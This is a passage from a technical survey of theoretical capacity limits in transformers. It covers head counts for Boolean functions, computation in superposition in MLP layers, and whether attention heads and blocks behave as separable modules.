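The proof uses a theorem by Erdős and Szekeres. Whatever attention weights the head assigns to the numbers from 1 to M, we can pick out about √M of the numbers, in increasing order, whose weights either never fall or never rise. Suppose they never fall. Each selected number must be recognisable as the minimum when it appears alongside n − 1 copies of a larger selected number, which has at least as much weight, so its value vector must stand out from those of all the larger numbers in the selection. If the weights never rise, the same argument applies to the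 maximum. A long series of vectors that each stand out from all the later ones needs either many dimensions or high precision.

At realistic sizes, the theorem may rule nothing out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 numbers, the right-hand side is at most 224, however long the list is. A head with 64 dimensions and 16 bits of precision can easily make the left-hand side larger than that. The bound becomes restrictive only when the range of numbers is very large and the lists are very long.

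### How many heads a Boolean function needs

The XOR of n bits, also called parity, is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Hsu and Xu consider a layer with H heads whose readout takes the sign of a polynomial of degree D. A linear readout has degree 1. They prove that the layer can compute the XOR of n bits only if

D × H ≥ n

Each head's output is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both linear in the bits. Putting H such fractions over a common denominator produces polynomials of degree at most H, and a readout of degree D raises this to at most D × H. A polynomial whose sign gives the XOR of n bits is known to need degree at least n, so D × H must be at least n. Hsu and Xu also construct layers that reach this limit. For 12 bits, a linear readout needs 12 heads, while a readout of degree 4 needs three.

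Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) study the linear case more generally in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*. They define the head complexity of a function as the smallest number of heads that one attention layer, without an MLP block, needs to compute it. The XOR of k bits has a head complexity of exactly k.

Their proof that k heads can't handle k + 1 bits is short, and it also covers heads that treat each position differently:

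1. The layer's answer depends on the sign of a sum of k fractions, one per head. Each numerator and each denominator is a sum of terms that depend on at most one bit, and the denominators are positive.
2. Multiplying the sum by all the denominators doesn't change its sign. It now consists of products of k factors, so each product depends on at most k bits and leaves out at least one.
3. Add up the result over all possible inputs, with a plus sign if the XOR is 0 and a minus sign if it is 1. For any product, flipping a bit that it leaves out reverses the sign without changing the product. Everything therefore cancels, and the total is zero.
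4. If the layer always gave the right answer, none of the signed results would be negative and some would be positive, so the total could not be zero.

The argument holds for heads of any dimension or precision. In this respect it is stronger than the one-layer bound for induction, which does not rule out a sufficiently wide or precise model.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that 2^n heads are enough for any n-bit function. Any such function is a sum of at most 2^n products of bits, and one head can detect whether all the bits in a given product are 1.

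Almost all functions of n bits need nearly that many heads. There are 2^(2^n) such functions, and layers with k heads can compute at most 2^(c k n²) of them, for some constant c. Most functions therefore need a number of heads at least proportional to 2^n/n², which is about 2,600 for 20 bits if we ignore the constant.

The counting argument doesn't identify any of these difficult functions, and they may have little to do with language. The XOR of 20 bits needs only 20 heads. Rajaraman and colleagues leave open whether any explicit, natural family of functions needs exponentially many heads.

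These limits also apply only if the readout is linear, and a transformer usually has an MLP block after each attention layer. According to Hsu and Xu, one head is enough to compute the XOR of n bits if the readout can use a polynomial of degree n. A layer with few heads may therefore still compute such functions if its MLP block does more of the computation.

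## How many features one MLP layer can compute

An MLP block can compute only a limited number of features. Suppose the residual stream already represents "this text is in French" and "this text is a recipe", and a later block needs "this text is a French recipe". An MLP block can compute this third feature as the AND of the first two, since it is present only if both are. By sharing neurons, a block can compute more features of this kind than it has neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition, but far fewer than it can represent.

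### Why computing costs more than representing

If only a few features are active at once, the number of features that n dimensions can represent grows exponentially with n, because a high-dimensional space contains a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. Representing m′ features therefore takes a number of dimensions proportional to log m′, so going from a million features to a trillion only doubles the number of dimensions needed.

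To compute features, the weights must also determine which inputs each new feature depends on. Theorists study this with a simple task in which a network receives m inputs, each 0 or 1, and must output the ANDs of m′ chosen pairs. Only a few inputs are 1 at a time. One ReLU neuron can compute one AND, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Theorists ask how many neurons the task needs if the ANDs share them.

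### Counting the possible lists of ANDs

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) answers this with a counting argument like the one for token relations. The argument considers one fixed architecture that must be able to compute any list of m′ ANDs, with the parameters determining which list.

Four inputs form six pairs, so there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ordered lists of three different ANDs. Each list needs its own parameter setting, and six bits allow only 64 settings, so the parameters must contain at least seven bits. A list of m′ different outputs can be ordered in m′! ways, so the number of bits needed grows at least in proportion to m′ log m′.

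If the network has a fixed number of n × n weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, its total number of bits is proportional to n². It therefore needs at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons per layer to compute m′ features, so n neurons per layer can compute at most about n²/log n features.

Just specifying the order of a million ANDs takes about 18.5 million bits, so a layer with a single square matrix and 8 bits per weight would need at least 1,520 neurons. Representing a million features takes only some multiple of about 20 neurons (log₂ 1,000,000).

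A network that is allowed some mistakes could use the same parameter setting for two lists that almost always give the same outputs. Adler and Shavit therefore select lists that differ on many inputs. If every pair of lists differs on more than 20% of the test inputs, a network that is wrong on at most 10% can't use the same setting for both lists in a pair. The requirement still grows in proportion to m′ log m′.

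The argument holds for any activation function and any way the network computes its answer. But it limits an architecture that has to handle every possible list, and a network built for one particular function may be much smaller, as Shi and colleagues point out. Adler and Shavit conclude that developers can compress a model only so far before it loses abilities. Applying this to a real model would require showing that the model's tasks vary as freely as the lists do.

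### Six ANDs on four neurons

Adler and Shavit construct a network that comes close to the limit. The main idea is to give each AND a channel, which is a small set of neurons that both of its inputs connect to.

Suppose there are 12 inputs in six pairs, and we want the AND of each pair. Four neurons are enough if each AND uses a different two of them:

- A uses neurons 1 and 2
- B uses neurons 1 and 3
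- C uses neurons 1 and 4
- D uses neurons 2 and 3
- E uses neurons 2 and 4
- F uses neurons 3 and 4

Every connection has a weight of 1, and every neuron subtracts 1 before applying ReLU. To read an AND, we average its two neurons and check whether the result exceeds 0.75.

| Active inputs | Neurons 1 to 4 | Readings for A, B, C, D, E, F | ANDs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs of A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A (right) |
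| One of A, one of B | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | none (right) |
| One of A, one of F | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | none (right) |
| One each of A, B and D | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | A, B and D (wrong) |

The layer's output is always correct if at most two inputs are active. With three, the overlaps can add up to wrong outputs, so the scheme depends on sparsity.

In the general construction, each channel is a random set of neurons whose size is proportional to log m′. Larger channels make overlaps less harmful. For example, if two channels of 20 neurons share one neuron, activity in one channel adds only 0.05 to the value read from the other.

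The full task is harder because the inputs arrive in superposition and the outputs must leave in superposition, ready for the next layer. The construction takes three steps:

1. Estimate each input by averaging the neurons that represent it.
2. Send both inputs of each AND to its channel, subtract 1 and apply ReLU.
3. Average over each channel to estimate the AND, encode all the results in superposition again, and round away the remaining noise.

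Estimating the inputs in step 1 and sending them to their channels are both linear operations, so the builder can multiply the two matrices in advance and store only the n × n product. The estimates therefore don't need one neuron per input. The averaging and encoding in step 3 can be combined in the same way.

Channels become crowded if one input appears in too many ANDs. For inputs that appear in more than m′^(1/4) of them (about 32 for a million ANDs), the construction instead gives each input one reusable set of neurons and reads each AND from the neurons its two inputs share. The full construction needs a number of neurons proportional to √m′ × log m′, which exceeds the lower bound only by a factor of about √(log m′). Its outputs are exact, so errors don't build up over many such steps.

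These figures assume at most two active inputs. Allowing v active inputs adds a factor that grows with v × 2^v, which is 8 for two inputs but 10,240 for ten.

### Computing every pair at once

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a related task, universal AND, in which the network computes the AND of every pair of inputs. In the paper's construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs and becomes active if at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons that read both inputs of a pair gives an estimate of that pair's AND. Other active inputs add noise, but if few inputs are active, the average can be as accurate as required.

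The required number of neurons grows only as a power of log m if each input has its own dimension, and roughly with √m if the inputs are in superposition. Both results seem to break Adler and Shavit's limit, which would require at least about m neurons for the roughly m²/2 pairs that m inputs form.

The results are compatible because the tasks differ. When the network must compute the AND of every pair, there is only one possible set of ANDs, so its parameters don't have to specify which ones to compute. Whatever reads the layer has to pick out a particular AND, and Hänni and colleagues don't count the read-out weights. A later layer that used a million particular ANDs in a particular order would have to specify that selection and order in its own parameters.

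The logarithmic factors can also be large. With separate inputs, the bound for universal AND includes a factor of log m to the eighth power. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million inputs this factor alone is about 25 billion, only 20 times smaller than the number of pairs.

Hänni and colleagues' estimates are approximate, so errors could grow from layer to layer. To prevent this, they insert an error-correcting layer after each layer of ANDs, which moves values near 0 or 1 closer to those values. For a single feature, a suitable function would be

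2 ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.75)

which turns 0.1 into 0 and 0.9 into 1. The correcting layer has to do this for all features at once with fewer neurons than features. This works if the number of features is at most about n^1.5, so a deep network of this kind needs roughly m^(2/3) neurons per layer instead of √m.

| | Hänni and colleagues | Adler and Shavit |
|---|---|---|
| Task for one step | AND of every pair of m inputs | Any ordered list of m′ ANDs |
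| Output | Estimates within a chosen error | Exact after rounding |
| Neurons for one step, ignoring logarithms | √m | √m′ |
| Many steps in a row | m^(2/3) neurons, right on almost all sparse inputs | √m′ neurons, right on all sufficiently sparse inputs |

Some indirect evidence suggests that language models correct errors. Hänni and colleagues mention experiments in which small changes to GPT-2's activations barely affected its output, though they consider this weak evidence of error correction. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites later perturbation experiments that suggest error correction for specific features in larger models.

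Hänni and colleagues also prove that every pairwise AND can be read linearly from a sufficiently wide MLP layer with random weights. Being able to read an AND from a trained model's neurons is therefore not evidence that the model learned to compute it, or that any later block uses it.

### Channels in small trained networks

Gradient descent sometimes finds channels. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 neurons and one output to return 1 if both inputs in at least one of eight pairs were active. In the trained network, the two inputs of each pair had nearly identical weights into the neurons that raised the output, as the channel construction predicts. The channels also overlapped: one pair used six neurons and another used four, with two neurons in common, and one neuron helped compute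 four of the eight ANDs.

Some neurons in the trained network also lowered the output when only one member of a pair was active, which helped to cancel false signals from overlapping channels. The construction does not include this mechanism.

The pattern was clear enough that the researchers could recover the formula from the first layer's weights. They paired each input with the one whose weights were most similar in absolute value. This almost always identified all the pairs if the network had seen enough training data to do its task well.

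This network had twice as many neurons as ANDs, so it could have used a separate neuron for each. Adler and colleagues suggest that it shared neurons anyway because there are many more ways to arrange overlapping channels than separate ones, which makes training more likely to find an overlapping arrangement. Neurons with several functions therefore don't show that a layer lacks capacity.

As formulas made of four-input ANDs grew longer, training errors began to appear once there were about as many ANDs as neurons. That is far below the quadratic growth the theory allows, although a test with 16 to 64 neurons is weak evidence about growth rates. The task also required only one output, so the network did not have to keep the results of the ANDs separate.

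### A dense solution and a disputed one

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on universal AND and found no small channels. The network typically had 100 inputs, three of them active, and 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs of inputs. Each neuron gave every input one of two nonzero weights, such as 0.1 for about three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

For any pair of inputs, this divides the neurons into four groups. Neurons in group P have the positive weight for both inputs, those in Q only for the first, those in R only for the second, and those in S for neither. If we ignore all other inputs and add a bias of 0.05, the activations are as follows.

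| Group | Neither input active | Only the first | Only the second | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Q | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| S | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × (P − Q − R + S) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND. For every pair, each neuron belongs to one of the four groups, so every neuron contributes to every output. The other active input adds noise, which the read-out reduces by averaging over many neurons. By Newgas's approximate calculation, this gives less noise than Hänni and colleagues' construction when very few inputs are active, because each AND can use all the neurons instead of a small subset. Weight decay probably also favours spreading each computation across many neurons.

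The network used the dense solution even when it had enough neurons to give each AND its own neuron. But it's unclear how much the first layer had learned, since freezing it at random values led to a similar read-out. The two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. The network also had a large read-out matrix, so it didn't face the parameter constraint that Adler and Shavit's theorem describes.

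In another test, a network with 50 neurons must compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. An early version seemed to succeed, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced this result to a side effect of the set-up, which mixed the other inputs into the target outputs. Without this mixing, the network did no better than one that computed the ReLU of 50 inputs and ignored the rest.

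*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the mixture and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, the network again learned half the functions and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well. A higher power favours many moderate errors over fewer large ones. For example, 100 errors of 0.8 have a larger sum of squares than 50 errors of 1 (64 compared with 50), but a smaller sum of fourth powers (41 compared with 50).

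In the trained network, each function used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. When the researchers moved one function's activations onto another function's neurons, the strongest output changed to the second function in every case they tested. This is good causal evidence that the sets of neurons identify the functions. Sharing neurons made the outputs about 19% too small on average. The network computed twice as many functions as it had neurons, which is a modest gain compared with what the constructions allow for very wide layers.

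### A low average error can hide failure on most inputs

Average error is a poor measure of success when almost every correct output is 0. In Newgas's task, three active inputs make three of the 4,950 ANDs true. A network that always outputs 0 would get 99.94% of its outputs right but miss all three true ANDs every time. Newgas avoided this by giving the rarer cases more weight in the loss.

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. In its setup, a vector stores m features in random directions, k of them active, and a separate threshold unit computes each possible AND from the vector. The paper's limits are on the number of dimensions the vector needs, not the number of neurons. In one simulation, 1,024 of about a trillion features were active and the vector had 273,387 dimensions. At least one output was wrong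 on 85% of inputs, yet the expected share of wrong outputs was only 7 × 10⁻²², because nearly all the ANDs had no active input and were easy to get right.

The width therefore depends on what counts as success. When m is extremely large compared with k, the requirements are approximately these.

| Requirement | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|
| The share of wrong outputs is close to zero | Many times k |
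| All outputs are right on a typical input | 2k log m |
| The expected number of wrong outputs is close to zero | 4k log m |
| All outputs are right on every possible input | Proportional to k² log m |

The two middle rows assume the best common threshold for the units, while the last assumes a threshold halfway between one and two active inputs. The third row requires more than the second because errors come in groups. If an inactive feature looks active, its AND with each of the 1,024 active features may be wrong at once. Inputs where this happens can be so rare that a typical input has no errors, but produce so many errors that the expected number is still large.

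The warning applies to most claims about computation in superposition. A low average loss shows only that a network meets the weakest requirement, and Li and colleagues recommend stating which requirement a result establishes. Even their second requirement concerns random inputs, so a network that meets it may still fail on inputs chosen to make the features interfere.

### Neurons that serve a thousand features

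If a layer computes close to the maximum number of features, its neurons can't each have one function. Ignoring constant factors, Adler and Shavit's construction for a million ANDs has about 20,000 neurons and uses 20 of them for each AND, so the average neuron helps compute 1,000 ANDs. Removing one neuron would lower the readings of those ANDs by 5% each, which might not change any answers.

Nobody has shown that MLP blocks in language models are this close to their limits. But the trained networks shared neurons between features even when they had spare capacity, so the problem for ablation studies can arise below the limit too.

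Sharing neurons doesn't rule out a double dissociation either. In the four-neuron example, removing neuron 1 breaks A but not F, and removing neuron 4 breaks F but not A. A researcher who tested only those two ANDs might call neuron 1 the module for A, although removing it also breaks B and C. Disconnecting A's two inputs from neurons 1 and 2 would remove only A, so A's channel is separable even though its neurons are not. In Newgas's network, every AND uses every neuron, and the ANDs differ only in the direction along which the read-out combines the activations.

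## Whether a limit on one block shows that blocks are modules

The capacity theorems limit how many token relations an attention layer can hold and how many features an MLP layer can compute. They may seem to support a modular picture of the whole network, through an argument like this:

1. A network's work consists of separate subtasks.
2. One block carries out each subtask.
3. A block of a given size can carry out only so many subtasks.
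4. The network's capacity is therefore the sum of the capacities of its blocks.

The theorems prove only that a block has a limit, and only for artificial subtasks such as ANDs and token relations. Each theorem starts from a list of subtasks, so it assumes that the work divides into them. Calling blocks modules means claiming that a single block carries out each subtask, and only experiments on trained networks can support that claim. So far they give it little support, since ablating the blocks identified with one task usually harmed other tasks about as much. The final sum also assumes that blocks neither share subtasks nor reuse each other's work.

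### Limits that hold without modules

The lower bounds come from counting how many settings a model's parameters can have. Adler and Shavit prove their bound for any fixed procedure that takes an input and a string of parameters, even if it isn't a neural network or couldn't run on a computer. For example, the bound applies to a program that looks up the ANDs in a text file. Adler's bound for attention assumes query and key matrices, but it holds however the layer combines its heads' scores.

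Modular and non-modular models must both obey these bounds, so the bounds can't be evidence for either. Suppose a network has two blocks with 10 bits each, and every fact takes 4 bits. The network can hold at most 20/4 = 5 facts. If each fact has to fit inside one block, each block holds two facts and leaves two bits unused, so the network holds only four. It can hold five only if it splits one fact between the blocks. Adding blocks raises the limit whether or not facts can be split, because each block adds bits.

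### What the multi-head construction proves

Adler's construction, which gives each head its own source tokens, proves that a layer can divide relations between heads efficiently, but not that every efficient layer divides them this way or that gradient descent finds such a division.

Even if training found it, the heads would be strange modules. With 256 tokens and eight heads, removing one head would break 32 relations and leave the other 224 intact, which is a clean dissociation. But any grouping of the tokens works, so a head can be the only one handling a set of relations without having a function that a researcher could name.

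Adler's experiments report how well a layer performs with each number of heads and each total key dimension, but not which trained head recognises which relation. The best number of heads grew as the construction predicts, but the same trend could occur if heads shared relations, as long as more heads reduced interference. Adler also suggests that several heads in a language model may hold the same important relation, because extra copies reduce noise.

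Checking whether training has divided the work among the heads would be straightforward. In the version that takes the largest score, one head always scores highest for a given pair, even if the work is not divided, so a researcher would need to check whether other heads also exceed the threshold. In the softmax version, the layer sums the heads' attention weights, and Adler's proof uses a threshold of 0.5. Two heads that each put a weight of 0.3 on the right token would pass together, although neither would pass alone.

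In the small MLPs that Adler and colleagues trained, channels like those in Adler and Shavit's construction formed gradually from random weights. When the formulas became too complex for the channels to fit, the networks seemed to have no other method. This is good evidence that a theoretical construction can predict what networks learn in training, but the channels share neurons, so it isn't evidence that each feature has its own unit. The network that Newgas trained on a related task didn't develop small channels.

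Toy attention models also show that two layers can behave alike but divide the work differently among their heads. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* argues that training can push a model towards spreading relations over several heads. *Gated Attention Blocks* started with models that had spread relations this way on simple skip-trigram tasks. It trained a modified attention block to reproduce the original block's outputs, with a sparsity penalty that discouraged using several heads for one relation. The new block assigned each relation to a single head. So neither a layer's behaviour nor a limit on what it can do determines how its heads divide the work.

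### Heads that specialise only with enough data

Whether heads specialise also depends on the training data, which the capacity theorems don't take into account. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained copies of a small BERT model from scratch on datasets of different sizes. They measured how often the best head's attention linked a word to its grammatical parent, such as a subject to its verb. The score rose sharply over a certain range of dataset sizes. All the copies had the same architecture, so the same counting bounds applied to models with and without specialised heads. But the score uses only attention patterns, so it doesn't show that the models needed these heads.

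Catteau and colleagues then analysed a simpler task mathematically. An attention layer must find the one informative token in a sequence. That token carries a mixture of hidden features, and the layer averages the outputs of its heads. The result depends on

α = number of training sequences / dimension of each token

As α increases, the heads abruptly start to specialise. When the features differ in strength, the heads learn the strongest first and need more data to learn the weaker ones. The calculation relies on an unproved assumption from statistical physics, but its results agreed with simulations.

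With little data and only a weak penalty on large weights, the heads differed because each had fitted random quirks of the training examples, not because they had learned different features. Different attention patterns are therefore not enough to show that heads have specialised.

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, studied how the same kind of model changes during training. Its heads began unspecialised, then aligned with the features one after another, in an order that depended on how strong each feature was in the data. A capacity theorem for token relations, by contrast, treats every relation alike.

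### Subtasks that run through several layers

*Circuits in Superposition 2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a network that has separate subtasks and limited capacity, but no block for each subtask. The construction packs T small networks, each with L layers of d neurons, into a large network with L layers of D neurons. Each small neuron uses several large ones, and two small neurons from different networks have at most one large neuron in common. The assignment changes from layer to layer. If at most z small networks are active at once, the number that fits is roughly

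T ≈ D² / (z² d²)

ignoring logarithms. With D = 10,000, d = 10 and z = 10, about 10,000 small networks fit, compared with 1,000 if each had its own neurons. Every small network runs through all the layers, and every layer takes part in all the small networks. The limit still grows with the number of parameters, as the modular argument predicts, although its central premise is false.

The construction also has a source of error that single-layer theorems don't cover. Signals from active small networks leak into inactive ones and return as noise in the next layer, so the largest errors appear only from the second layer onwards. The first version, *Circuits in Superposition*, underestimated how fast this noise grows.

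The corrected version has worked in practice only when the large network is lightly loaded. *Rotations in Superposition* tested it with hand-written weights, and according to a comment there, it works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. At that load, sharing neurons fits more small networks than giving each one its own neurons only if D is more than 250 times d. Because the weights were written by hand, the construction shows what weights can express but is little evidence of what training would find.

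Some evidence suggests that features in language models also span layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of two attention layers in an 18-layer model. A single autoencoder for both layers reached the same error as two separate ones with about half as many active features. Some features may be spread over both layers, but the result could also arise because the later layer repeats information from the earlier one, since a joint autoencoder could then use one feature where separate ones would need two.

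### Extra heads cannot always replace extra layers

Adding up the capacities of blocks also ignores their order. Suppose a prompt lists the city where each company makes each of its products, then lists each person's employer, and ends with "Ana, bicycles". The model must name the city where Ana's employer makes bicycles. The first layer can look up the employer at the position of "Ana". The second can copy the employer to the position of "bicycles", and the third can look up the city there.

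The model could look up cities in advance at the positions in the list of employers. But those positions contain no information about which product the prompt will end with, because language models usually attend only to earlier tokens.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove a general result for tasks like this. A model with L + 1 layers can follow a chain of L lookups with a number of parameters that grows only as a power of log n, where n is the length of the prompt. A model with L layers can't do it if

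H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of heads per layer, d is their dimension and p is the number of bits per number. Larger MLP blocks don't help, because the proof allows any computation at each position between attention layers. For long enough prompts, one more layer can therefore do what a large increase in the number of heads per layer cannot.

At realistic sizes, though, the theorem rules out almost nothing. With two layers and a million tokens, the right-hand side is 1,000,000^(1/256), or about 1.06, and any ordinary two-layer model has a far larger H × d × p. The theorem shows how the requirement grows, but it isn't useful for predicting which existing models will fail.

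Chen and colleagues also show that a single layer can follow the whole chain if the model outputs each intermediate answer and takes it as input for the next step. The same heads then perform several lookups in turn, so we can't infer how many blocks were used from the number of subtasks in a long piece of reasoning.

A separate question is whether running many heads together takes less time than running them one by one. Some problems take less time when many instances are solved together. With the best known methods, computing the sum of n products of n × n matrices takes about n^3.251 operations, compared with n^3.372 for computing every product separately. But Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* that, for transformers in general, running L layers of H heads takes essentially as long as running L × H heads one by one. For small embeddings,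 the proof relies on a widely used but unproven conjecture. For large ones, it covers only algorithms built from arithmetic operations, exponentials and logarithms.

This result concerns running time and doesn't show how a trained model divides its work. For small embeddings, the proof chooses the weights so that each head checks a different vector, which means the heads have separate jobs by construction. A trained model whose heads duplicate one another could still be run with less computation, as the pruning studies suggest.

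### When the modular picture is a useful approximation

The modular picture works best when a network has many subtasks, each subtask uses few parts, and few subtasks are active at once. The construction that computes a million ANDs with about 20,000 neurons is an example. It uses 20 neurons for each AND, so two random sets share 20 × 20 / 20,000 = 0.02 neurons on average. Removing one AND's neurons would leave about 98% of the other ANDs untouched. Most of the remaining 20,000 ANDs would lose one neuron of their 20, which would weaken them by 5%, often too little to change an answer. The ANDs also rarely interfere with each other, because few are active at once. A researcher could therefore study one AND almost as if no other AND used its neurons.

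In this example, however, the module is a set of 20 neurons, and removing the whole block would remove all million ANDs. The case for treating attention heads as modules is stronger, because in Adler's analysis a head that covers fewer tokens has less interference. Training may therefore favour giving each head its own relations if it pushes a layer close to its capacity.

Researchers could test this by training a layer on Adler's task with barely enough key dimension, then removing half of its heads. If each relation is handled by one head, about half of the relations should fail and the rest should work as before. If most relations instead became somewhat less reliable, that would count against treating heads as modules. The layer has to be near its limit because a larger one might keep a relation working through a spare copy in another head.
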